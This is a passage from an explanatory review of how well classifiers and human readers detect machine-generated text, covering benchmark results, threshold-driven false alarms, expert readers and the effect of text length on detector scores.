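RoBERTa flagged many more human answers as machine-generated on ELI5 than on HC3. Its average score for machine answers on ELI5 was still 0.999, so it caught practically all of them. Machine answers make up half of the test set, so almost all of the 20% of texts it got wrong must be human, which means it flagged about 41% of the human answers. Most of these errors came from the threshold, since a random machine answer still scored higher than a random human one 97.4% of the time.

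RoBERTa also assigned high probabilities to these wrong labels. The penalty used in training, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct label, averaged 1.44 over this test set. If the misclassified fifth of the texts accounted for nearly all of that, their average penalty was about 7, equivalent to giving a human-written answer a machine score of 0.999. A better threshold would have to be extremely close to 1.

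The CNN made the opposite error, missing nearly half of ELI5's machine answers. Its average score for machine answers fell from 0.99 to 0.53, while human answers averaged only 0.12. A lower threshold would catch more machine answers but also flag more human ones, because the CNN now scored the human answer higher in 17% of random human-machine pairs. The likely reason is that its filters respond to short phrases typical of ChatGPT, so answers score lower when Mistral uses different phrases. XGBoost, which relies partly on a list of stock phrases, failed in the same way, averaging 0.07 for human answers and 0.50 for machine answers.

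RoBERTa's false alarms depended on the training data as well as on the network. When it was trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3, instead of the reverse, its average score for human answers was only 0.11, and it misclassified similar numbers of human and machine answers.

A badly placed threshold can produce many false positives even on familiar text. ELECTRA had an AUROC of 0.997 on HC3, but an accuracy of only 86%. By the same calculation as for RoBERTa, it flagged about 27% of HC3's human answers as machine-generated. The share was 19% for BERT, 6% for RoBERTa and under 1% for the CNN, although all four detectors had nearly the same AUROC.

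### What made the second dataset unfamiliar

Baidya and colleagues describe HC3 as formal and ELI5 as conversational, and attribute the drop in scores to the change of domain. But 69% of HC3's pairs come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the human writing in the two datasets should have a lot in common. The increase in human answers that RoBERTa labels as machine-generated therefore needs another explanation.

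The team also tested HC3-trained detectors on answers by five open models whose output wasn't in the training data, using 200 answers per model for each dataset. On HC3, RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five models. On ELI5 it fell as low as 0.858, for answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B, and catching 95% of those answers meant flagging 41% of the human ones. DeBERTa's AUROC on ELI5 was only 0.50 to 0.61. The same five models wrote the machine answers in both tests, so unfamiliar generators alone can't explain the gap. The questions also differed, but the human answers, or the way each dataset formats them, are a plausible cause. A classifier given raw text can use differences in spacing or punctuation that no reader would associate with authorship.

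A generator's similarity to ChatGPT also did not predict how easy it was to detect. The team used DeBERTa's internal vectors to measure how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's. The two Qwen2.5 models were closest and caused the largest losses for several detectors. Distance and loss were negatively correlated on every measure, but only one of the six correlations was statistically significant.

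Detectors that need no training performed more consistently across the two datasets. Scoring texts by their perplexity under the smallest GPT-2 gave an AUROC of 0.91 on both, well below a trained classifier on familiar text but above the CNN on unfamiliar text. Asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the text was less consistent, with an AUROC of 0.85 on HC3 and 0.91 on ELI5. Adding labelled examples to its instructions lowered these scores to 0.72 and 0.78. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters did little better than chance when given the same task.

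### M4 and MAGE

Two older benchmarks vary the subject and the generator separately. For *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) collected human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, scientific abstracts and peer reviews. They had six generators, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, write counterparts from the same titles or questions. They regarded repeated line breaks and bullet points in the machine texts as artefacts that would make detection too easy.

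When trained and tested on the same type of text, RoBERTa identified ChatGPT's writing with an accuracy of 98.0% on peer reviews, 99.7% on Wikipedia and WikiHow, and 100% on abstracts. Its accuracy could drop sharply on other types. After training on Wikipedia articles by davinci-003, an OpenAI model slightly older than ChatGPT, RoBERTa was close to guessing on the same model's Reddit answers, while ELECTRA got 87.9% of them right. Wang and colleagues suspect that ELECTRA's pretraining helps, because it involves detecting replaced words, which resembles detecting machine text. Training on Reddit usually carried over best to other types of text, and training on abstracts or peer reviews carried over worst, probably because academic writing is specialised.

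When the subject stayed the same but the generator changed, RoBERTa outperformed ELECTRA, reversing their order on unfamiliar subjects. Averaged over all pairs of training and test generators, RoBERTa scored 95.9% on abstracts and 99.4% on Wikipedia, against 72.5% and 76.6% for ELECTRA. BLOOMz, an open model tuned mainly on standard language-processing tasks, was the hardest generator to detect, and detectors trained on other generators often missed more than half of its texts. The commercial detector GPTZero, which was not trained on this dataset, was also uneven, detecting 87% of ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles but 26% of its abstracts.

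An unfamiliar language can lower accuracy even more. Wang and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, on Urdu news and ChatGPT's imitations of it. Its accuracy was 99.9% on Urdu and between 50% and 51% on every other language. When trained on English, it scored 96.5% on Arabic but only 57.7% on Urdu. An update to the generator affected detection much less. A detector trained on ChatGPT's Reddit answers from March 2023 still had an F1 of 99.4% on answers from September.

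In *MAGE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used a larger collection, with ten sources of human writing and 27 generators. They tested human readers on it, along with fastText, RoBERTa and Longformer, a transformer of about RoBERTa's size that accepts longer texts. They removed line breaks and standardised punctuation, so the detectors had to rely mostly on the words.

With all sources and generators mixed together, RoBERTa-base recognised 72% of the human texts and 95% of the machine texts, with an AUROC of 0.96. Longformer recognised 83% and 98%, which Li and colleagues attribute to its longer input limit. But the average text had only about 264 words, which fits within RoBERTa's 512-token limit, so input length can explain only part of the difference. The human readers averaged 54.5% across the two classes, barely above chance.

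The next table gives the share of human texts and the share of machine texts that each classifier labelled correctly, followed by the AUROC.

| Test texts | fastText | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| One source, one generator, both familiar | 95%, 94%, 0.98 | 97%, 96%, 0.99 |
| All sources and generators, all familiar | 86%, 71%, 0.83 | 83%, 98%, 0.99 |
| New generators | 83%, 54%, 0.74 | 83%, 90%, 0.95 |
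| New sources | 54%, 73%, 0.72 | 38%, 99%, 0.93 |
| New sources, with GPT-4 as the generator | 72%, 69%, 0.74 | 53%, 99%, 0.94 |

The first row shows that fastText can detect machine-generated text when the task is narrow. Its averaged word scores worked less well once the training set mixed ten kinds of writing and many generators, since a word typical of machine text in a film review may be ordinary in a scientific abstract. On new sources it had trouble ranking machine text above human text, with an AUROC of 0.72, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

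Longformer's errors on new sources came mostly from its threshold, as RoBERTa's did on ELI5. It labelled 62% of the human texts as machine-generated, yet its AUROC was 0.93. Li and colleagues then chose a better threshold using 0.1% of the data from the new sources, which in one case was only four texts. The share of human texts labelled correctly rose from 38% to 83%, while the share of machine texts labelled correctly fell from 99% to 81%. On the GPT-4 texts, the corresponding shares with the new threshold were 89% and 84%. This correction needs only a few texts of the new kind, but someone has to collect them and find out whether a person or a machine wrote each one.

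The human texts that Longformer wrongly flagged as machine-generated had unusually low perplexity, meaning that their wording was predictable. Longformer was most likely to make this mistake on short everyday stories and two collections of news. It had apparently learned to treat predictable wording as a sign of machine generation, although it was not given perplexity scores. Among new generators, OpenAI's were the hardest to detect. Longformer caught 83% of their texts when the model had continued a human opening, but 67% when the instructions named the topic and the kind of publication.

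MAGE and M4 seem to report opposite errors on unfamiliar text. In M4, Wang and colleagues found that detectors tended to mistake machine text for human writing when the subject or generator was new, whereas in MAGE, Longformer tended to mistake human writing for machine text. Both findings can be true, because in the HC3 and ELI5 results, the more common error depended on the classifier and the training set. Users therefore can't assume that a detector will be cautious about labeling unfamiliar writing as machine-generated.

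### Open detectors in April 2026

*Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) compared 15 versions of six free, openly available detection systems on seven English test sets drawn from four benchmarks, including MAGE and RAID. Every version had an AUROC of 0.60 or less on at least one test set, and all but one reached at least 0.82 on another. Binoculars, for instance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, and the best version of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.59 to 1.00. Eleven of the 15 versions had their lowest score on one of two test sets in which a model had reworded the texts, so these minimums overstate how hard ordinary unfamiliar text is to classify.

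Stowe and Patil also trained their own classifiers for the comparison, using 10,000 texts from each benchmark. Training on the matching benchmark gave the best result on five of the seven test sets. On the two sets that MAGE's creators built from new sources, classifiers trained on other benchmarks did better than those trained on MAGE. A bigger or more varied training set might therefore solve some of the problem.

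They then ran the detectors on three collections of human writing: amateur stories, essays by secondary students and short Twitter posts. The first three columns below show the share of each collection that each detector correctly labelled as human. The last column shows each detector's recall on the machine texts in the seven test sets.

| Detector | Stories | Student essays | Twitter posts | Recall |
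|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 90% | 100% | 97% | 50% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Falcon) | 75% | 83% | 96% | 63% |
| RoBERTa trained on an extension of HC3 | 53% | 69% | 100% | 83% |
| RoBERTa trained on MAGE | 37% | 54% | 3% | 91% |
| RoBERTa trained on RAID | 32% | 4% | 15% | 91% |

No system in the study exceeded 80% both in its average over the human collections and in recall. The three RoBERTa classifiers use the same network and differ only in their training texts, yet the share of student essays they label as human ranges from 4% to 69%. It therefore makes little sense to call RoBERTa a good or bad detector without specifying its training data.

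Some of the contrast between the rows again comes from the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Binoculars ranked 11th of 15 for recall on average. Stowe and Patil then set each detector's threshold so that the share of machine texts it missed equaled the share of human texts it wrongly flagged. Binoculars' scores for the texts stayed the same, but it now ranked first for recall on every test set, and its average rank for precision dropped from about third to about twelfth.

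### How far results on older generators carry over

All of these tests use generators much less capable than those of late 2026. HC3 contains ChatGPT's answers from the GPT-3.5 period, Mistral-7B is small even for an open model, and the newest generator in MAGE's tests is GPT-4. The April 2026 comparison uses recent detectors, but its benchmarks date from 2024. Baidya and colleagues list Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 among the models they have not yet tested, and their results cover only English answers to questions.

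Changing the generator affects false alarms least, because they depend on the human writing. RoBERTa would still misclassify 41% of ELI5's human answers if the strongest model available replaced Mistral. A detector retrained on newer text could have a different false alarm rate, but it would have to be tested separately on unfamiliar human writing.

Recall on older models is a much less reliable guide to recall on newer ones. A classifier that catches nearly all of ChatGPT's answers from 2023 may miss a newer model's, or may catch them just as easily if the newer model writes in the same way. The older results don't show which is more likely, because larger versions of Grover were consistently harder to detect, but in M4 ChatGPT was easier to detect than the earlier davinci-003. Stowe and Patil also left out commercial detectors, whose makers can keep adding text from new generators to the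 training set.

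## How well do human readers do, and do they notice what classifiers notice?

Most people do little better than guessing at telling whether a person or a language model wrote a short text. Some do much better. Five people who often use language models for their own writing work misjudged one of 300 articles when they voted together. Readers and classifiers tend to misjudge different texts. Readers look for statements that make no sense, while classifiers respond to how often a text uses common words.

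### Readers without practice

For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each person read five passages from stories, local news or recipes, each a little over 100 words long, and rated them on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Half of the readers had to tell human writing from GPT-2's output, and the other half from the output of GPT-3, its much larger successor. Both models had three human samples of the same genre to imitate.

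Readers classified passages correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when it came from GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. With GPT-3, readers labeled about two-thirds of the passages human, so they caught only 34% to 37% of the machine texts, depending on the genre. Their F1 for the machine class was between 0.40 and 0.44, while answering "machine" every time would score 0.67. Readers were no less confident with GPT-3 than with GPT-2, and about half of their answers were still "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

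The reasons readers gave help explain the result. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and 25% concerned content. GPT-3 already wrote fluent English, so its spelling was of little help in identifying its text. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence, with some attributing a grammatical error to a careless person and others to a poor machine.

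Clark and colleagues then tried three short trainings on 1,170 new readers. Accuracy on GPT-3 text rose to 52% with written instructions, 55% with three practice texts and explanations, and 53% with three pairs of human and machine texts. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference overall, and they made none within any single genre. They also shifted readers' attention toward content, which now accounted for half of the reasons readers gave.

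In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested whether 4,600 people could tell human-written from machine-generated self-descriptions. The texts were short profiles of the kind found on Airbnb, a dating site and a freelancing site. The Airbnb profiles had 30 to 60 words and the freelancers' profiles 60 to 90. The team generated the machine versions with GPT-2 and GPT-3, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of real profiles. In the three main experiments, readers were right 50% to 52% of the time. Offering them a three-dollar bonus for getting at least 9 of 12 profiles right made no difference, nor did telling them after each profile whether they were correct.

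The readers agreed with each other slightly more often than chance, so their answers were not random. Jakesch and colleagues therefore looked for text features that influenced the readers' verdicts, and checked whether the same features actually predicted machine authorship. In the table below, a value above 1 means the feature raised the odds of "machine", and a value below 1 means it lowered them.

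| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspected a machine | Odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Readers were right about nonsense and repetition, although they gave repetition far too little weight. They were wrong about the other three cues. They took unpredictable wording as a sign of machine authorship, but on these profiles it was a sign of a human author, as perplexity detectors assume. They also trusted profiles that mentioned family or used "I", though neither had a significant connection with the real author.

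The profiles contained weak clues that ordinary readers could see and could have used to do somewhat better. A separate group of 1,300 people marked profiles as nonsensical or repetitive without having to judge who wrote them. Counting a profile as machine-generated if at least a third of these people had marked it gave the right answer 58.8% of the time.

### Finding the sentence where a machine takes over

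In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) turned detection into a game. A player sees a human-written opening sentence and then up to nine more sentences, one at a time. At some point a language model may have taken over, and the player tries to stop at the first machine-generated sentence. Stopping there earns five points, stopping later earns one point less for each sentence of delay, and stopping too early earns nothing. The players were students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania, and most of the generated text came from versions of GPT-2.

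In 21,646 judgments, players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. They averaged 2.08 points, against 1.31 for random play. In rounds that contained machine text, 72.3% of the sentences they chose were machine-generated. This last figure is weak evidence of skill, because a player who always waited for the last sentence would reach 100%. Some students did this, and the team removed their answers.

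The game was hard regardless of the quality of the generated text. In a few rounds, the passage switched to a different news article instead of a machine continuation. Players scored only 2.75 out of 5 on average in these rounds, which Dugan and colleagues had expected them to find trivial. Players must therefore have missed some boundaries because they were inattentive or because it is difficult to decide after each sentence.

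Players differed widely in skill, and some improved. One group received extra course credit for playing for half an hour, whatever their score, and their results did not change with practice. The other group received a detailed guide to the errors that models make and earned credit based on their points, and their scores rose as they played more rounds. The design can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the incentive, but in the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score.

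Players' scores also varied with the reason they gave for stopping. Those who stopped because a sentence defied common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted an earlier one averaged between 2.5 and 2.6 points, while those who stopped because of bad grammar averaged 1.8. Common-sense errors were most frequent in recipes, where players could check each step against the ingredient list at the top. For example, a step that adds cream when the list includes none is probably machine-generated.

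### Readers who use language models to write

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got a very different result. They hired freelancers to read articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half, each from the title, subtitle and target length of one of the published articles. The readers judged whether a person or a model had written each article, marked the passages that led them to that verdict and explained it in a paragraph. They never learned which answers were correct.

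Russell and colleagues began with five readers. Four rarely or never used language models for writing, and they flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth, who edited model output every day, got almost everything right. The team then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well on the same 60 articles. On average, the five experts caught 92.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. The novices were nearly as confident as the experts, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experts.

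The experts then read four more batches of 60. Across all five batches, their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, a machine-generated one. The next table shows the share of machine articles caught, with the share of human articles wrongly flagged in brackets, for the three batches with unaltered model output. Each article accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
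|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) |
| Weakest single expert by recall | 87% (7%) | 80% (30%) | 17% (0%) |
| Pangram | 100% (0%) | 100% (3%) | 100% (0%) |
| GPTZero | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 77% (0%) |
| Binoculars | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 73% (0%) |

o1-pro, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, came out during the study, so none of the experts had practised on it. Four of them still caught at least 90% of its articles. The fifth caught 17%, because o1-pro used contractions and informal words, which this reader took as signs of a person. The majority vote hid the failure, since the other four outvoted this reader.

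The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They knew words that models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the novices suspected any word that seemed fancy. The experts also noticed lists of exactly three items, and quotations in which every source sounded like the article. With o1-pro, they pointed more often to signs of a human author. For example, journalists keep repeating "says", while models switch to "notes" and "explains".

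Each expert relied on different evidence. Only one noticed that the models often reused the same names, although Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Lists of words associated with AI writing could also mislead the experts. When they mistook a human-written article for a machine-generated one, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

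Five people are too few to show what share of frequent users could do this. By majority vote, they labeled none of the 150 human articles as machine-generated, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%. All 150 came from professional writers and editors, so the result may not apply to student essays or people writing in a second language.

### Why these results are compatible

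In Russell and colleagues' study, novices and experts read the same GPT-4o articles, but the novices were near chance and the experts were nearly always right. The articles must therefore have contained enough evidence, and the difference lay in the readers. Anyone who edits model output for a living constantly sees texts whose origin they know, much like a classifier's labelled training set. In earlier attempts to train readers, Clark and colleagues gave them only three practice texts, and the readers who received feedback from Jakesch and colleagues judged only a dozen profiles.

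More direct practice does seem to help. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and chose which one a person had written. Those who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate and better at judging their own ability than those who had to wait until the end. They had started out expecting machine style to be stiffer than it was. Choosing within a pair is easier than judging a single text, as it was for the Grover detectors, so feedback may also help more with pairs than with single texts.

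The machine texts also differed in how they were generated. The profiles came from models fine-tuned to imitate real profiles, and GPT-3 was given human samples in its prompt. GPT-4o and Claude wrote from an instruction, in the style they had acquired in training, which the experts had learned to recognise. The experts also had articles of up to 1,000 words to judge, whereas a dating or hosting profile was only a few sentences long. They earned two dollars per article and had to justify each verdict, while the median reader of a profile spent 14 seconds on it.

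Voting widens the gap further. If five readers are each right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$P = a^5 + 5a^4(1-a) + 10a^3(1-a)^2$$

If five readers make independent errors, their majority vote is right 99.1% of the time when each reader is right 90% of the time, but only 53.7% when each is right 52% of the time. Voting therefore does little for readers who are close to guessing. Real errors are never fully independent, but they come closer when experts look for different things than when they share one word list.

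### The evidence from 2026

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise machine-generated text, images or voices. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. One came from Szabó and colleagues, whose 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written short narratives 66% of the time. The other came from Kober and colleagues, whose participants chatted with either a person or a program. Participants were right 85% of the time if they knew in advance that their partner might be a program, and 52% of the time if they didn't.

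The count of two in 24 understates how well readers did, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each had judged. With only two readers, even perfect scores give a range of 34% to 100%, so a two-reader study could never count as clearly above chance. This excluded the results of two expert poets who both spotted the machine-generated poem, and of two raters of applications to a physical therapy course who identified machine-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

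Many of the other participants were experts in the subject of the text. University lecturers recognised 57% of machine-generated academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, and members of medical admissions committees were right about 56% of personal statements. Familiarity with writing in a field evidently does not teach a reader to recognise a language model's writing. This fits Russell and colleagues' finding that the useful experience was with the models.

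AI-edited text gives readers fewer clues, since the ideas and much of the wording are a person's. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 214 regular LinkedIn users. The team took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, revise them in several ways. Each participant judged one original and three revised posts.

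They recognised 67.3% of the human posts and 43.0% of the AI-edited ones. Joos and colleagues describe the overall accuracy of 49.1% as near chance, but this figure is hard to interpret, because participants could also answer "don't know", and three-quarters of the posts were AI-edited. It is more informative to compare how often participants suspected each kind of post:

| | Judged human | Judged AI-edited | Don't know |
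|---|---|---|---|
| 214 human posts | 67% | 22% | 10% |
| 642 AI-edited posts | 43% | 43% | 14% |

These readers suspected AI-edited posts nearly twice as often as human-written ones. Someone guessing would suspect both equally often, so the readers did notice something. Their judgments are still too unreliable to justify accusing anyone, since the readers missed more than half of the edited posts and suspected about one in five of the originals. The exact figures could also change on other material, because there were only six original posts.

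Readers suspected 48.9% of the posts revised by Claude, the stronger model, and 37.2% of those revised by Gemma. Joos and colleagues suggest that Claude's prose is more polished but also more recognisable. Claude also changed the posts more, adding length and formatting, and that alone could have given readers more to notice.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a larger study of news, reports that 1,054 participants rated machine and human fragments as equally likely to have a human author. This seems to show more clearly that readers can't tell the difference, but about 98% of the fragments were machine-generated. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest ability. The reported counts are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five fragments would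 have produced more than 5,000 judgments. The generators were GPT-4o and older models, so the study is weak evidence about how well readers can detect text from the models of late 2026.

### Suspicion outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment know they are being asked whether a machine wrote the text, but book buyers have to think of the possibility themselves. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories and used a language model to identify 38 (4.4%) in which the reviewer suspected a machine author. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. The sample favours reviews that other customers had marked as helpful, so it shows how visible the suspicion is rather than how many buyers share it.

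Books about generative AI may draw more accusations because they really contain more machine-generated text, which is more plausible given that the most accused titles were self-published. Or the subject may lead disappointed readers to suspect AI. We can't tell which from Dibia's data, because nobody knows how most of these books were written. But two of the accusations were certainly false, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer complained in 2024 that most of a book was AI-generated, and another wrote in 2025 that a book read like ChatGPT.

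Of the 36 reviews that made a clear accusation, seven gave no evidence. Eight pointed to the prose style, seven to shallow content and four to poor writing, all of which human authors can produce. Guides to computer security certificates, which follow a published list of exam topics, attracted six accusations, and none of these reviewers pointed to a visible trace of machine generation. Reviewers now seem to use "AI-generated" to mean that a book is formulaic.

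Seven reviews relied on firmer evidence, which doesn't depend on judging style and which other people can check. In four, the reviewer pointed to machine output visible in the product, such as pictures in a colouring book where leaves grew out of a character's head. In the other three, the reviewer doubted that the author existed, and one of these added that a herb guide showed photographs of the wrong plants. Most of this evidence is outside the wording, so neither a text classifier nor a reader given only the text would have it.

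### How the choice of words affects readers and classifiers

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* compares people directly with classifiers on the same kinds of GPT-2 text. The comparison turns on sampling, the rule for picking each token. Suppose the model gives five possible next words these probabilities:

| | the | a | his | every | purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
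| Unrestricted sampling | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Top-k sampling, *k* = 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Unrestricted sampling draws from the whole vocabulary, choosing each word in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely words, here two, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, the method Grover used, keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, here 85%. The number of words it keeps therefore changes at every step, from only a few when the model is almost sure of the next word to possibly thousands when it is unsure.

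The experiment used *k* = 40 for top-k sampling and *p* = 0.96 for nucleus sampling, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Nucleus sampling kept more than 500 candidates on average, so it was much closer to unrestricted sampling than to top-k. The team fine-tuned a separate BERT classifier for each method and trained a simple classifier that only counted words, ignoring their order, as fastText does without n-grams.

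The first human readers, from Mechanical Turk, scored around 50%. The team then recruited university students and discussed ten examples with them before the test. The results below are for 192-token excerpts, each beginning with one word of human text.

| Sampling method | BERT, accuracy | BERT, AUROC | Word counts, accuracy | Students, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 88% | 0.99 | 79% | 64% |
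| Nucleus | 81% | 0.89 | 60% | 77% |
| Unrestricted | 79% | 0.92 | 59% | 71% |

Both classifiers detected top-k text most easily, but the students found it hardest to detect. The students saw only 50 excerpts of each kind of text and gave 74 to 87 verdicts per kind, so the difference between their scores of 77% and 71% may be due to chance.

Longer excerpts made both human readers and classifiers more accurate, but helped classifiers least on text they could already detect from a short excerpt. BERT's accuracy on nucleus and unrestricted text rose from about 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% at 192 tokens. On top-k text, it was already above 80% at 16 tokens. When top-k text didn't start with a human-written word, BERT reached about 90% with two tokens, because the first token was always one of the same 40. Starting with one human-written word reduced that to about 65%.

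The students first saw 16 tokens of an excerpt, which then grew in steps to 192, and they gave a new verdict at each step. At 16 tokens, their most common answer by far was "possibly human", and most of their errors were mistaking machine text for human text. Their accuracy rose as they read more, reaching 71.4% across all three methods at 192 tokens. They needed much less text to settle on "human" than on "machine".

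Top-k sampling fooled people because it removed the mistakes they look for. Each unlikely word has a tiny probability, but there are so many that unrestricted sampling regularly picks one. By definition, about 4% of its draws fall outside the words that nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.96 would keep, or about eight tokens in a 192-token excerpt. One badly chosen word can send a sentence off topic or make it contradict the previous one, and readers notice. This seldom happens with top-k sampling because it chooses from only the 40 most likely words.

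Because of the same restriction, about 80% of top-k's opening tokens came from the 500 most common ones, while human writers and the other two methods used at least 1,100 different tokens to cover the same share. Readers don't see this pattern because no single sentence looks wrong and they don't count words as they read. A classifier effectively counts them, which explains how simple word counts could reach 79% on top-k text and only about 60% on the rest.

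The boundary game supports the part of this explanation about human readers. Dugan and colleagues varied how GPT-2 sampled its continuations, and players did best when the model drew from its entire vocabulary. The evidence about classifiers comes from testing them on text sampled differently from their training text. BERT trained on top-k text was right on only 44% of a test set sampled from the full vocabulary, and BERT trained on full-vocabulary text was right on 48% of a top-k test set. The classifiers had learned features of one sampling method that did not help them detect text produced by the other.

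The students' mistakes had little in common with the classifiers'. A student and a classifier agreed on 61% to 70% of the excerpts, and the accuracies in the table imply they would agree on 61% to 67% if their errors were unrelated. Two students agreed with each other on only 59%, which is also what unrelated errors would produce at their accuracy. When students mistook a human text for machine-generated text, the reason was often formatting that broke when the text was converted from a web page. Individual accuracy also varied here, from 58% to 85% among the ten students who judged at least 25 excerpts.

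Human readers and classifiers notice more of the same things when the readers are experienced and the text comes from newer models. Russell and colleagues' experts cited vocabulary more often than any other clue, and a classifier that counts words also detects overused ones. The experts had learned some of the statistical patterns that readers of GPT-2's text missed. They also judged originality and how quotations sounded, which are harder to reduce to counts. But these are the reasons the experts gave, and people don't always know what their judgements were based on. The explanations that language models write should be treated with the same caution.

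People and programs can also agree about which survey answers are machine-written. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters suspected that a language model had written 17.9% of the responses to an online survey. Automatic checks had flagged 80% of the participants whom the raters suspected. This agreement is much closer than that between the students and BERT, though it doesn't prove that either the raters or the checks were right.

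One experiment suggests that readers still notice something that simple measurements miss. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and told about half of them that a detector would scan the result. Other people then saw one piece from each group and chose the one they thought a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although the two groups' pieces did not differ in vocabulary, sentence structure or any other feature that Tabach measured. He tested for significance as if the 1,999 comparisons were independent, but they all involve the same 21 writers, so two or three warned participants who wrote more engagingly than the rest could account for the whole difference.

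## How does the length of a text change the score?

Short texts are harder to judge than long ones. Many detectors average a measurement over a text's tokens, and an average over few tokens depends heavily on chance. A trained classifier can also learn to treat shortness as a sign of machine authorship. As a result, a threshold that works for essays can produce many more or far fewer false alarms on comments or short answers. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), for example, the human texts that classifiers wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, while those they labelled correctly averaged 421.

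### Why a short text has an unstable score

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) works out how length affects detectors that average over tokens, such as those based on perplexity. If the tokens of a human text were independent, and the numbers they contributed had a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 1, the average over 100 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average over 25 tokens would have one of 0.2. Scores therefore vary more for shorter texts, in inverse proportion to the square root of their length.

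Tokens in real text depend on their neighbours, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent ones. Janga and Zhan allow for this with a factor ρ between 0 and 1, which turns *n* tokens into ρ*n* effective ones. If σ₀ is the standard deviation for single human tokens, the score of a human text with *n* tokens has the standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{\rho n}}$$

### Using a long-text threshold on short text

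Suppose someone sets a threshold on texts of length *n*₀ and wants a false-positive rate of 1%. If human scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, 1% of them lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the human average μ₀. Writing *z* for that number, the threshold is

$$\tau = \mu_0 + z\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{\rho n_0}}$$

On shorter texts of length *n*, the threshold stays where it was, but human scores spread out more, so more of them exceed it. Dividing the threshold's distance from the human average by the new standard deviation gives

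$$\frac{\tau-\mu_0}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{\rho n}} = z\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_0}}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = 1-\Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_0}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. Both σ₀ and ρ cancel out, so only the ratio of the two lengths matters:

| Length of the text | Threshold, in standard deviations above the human average | False-positive rate |
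|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| Half | 1.64 | 5.0% |
| A quarter | 1.16 | 12.2% |
| A twentieth | 0.52 | 30.1% |

These rates apply to strong and weak detectors alike, as long as the average human score is the same at every length.

### How much text a detector needs

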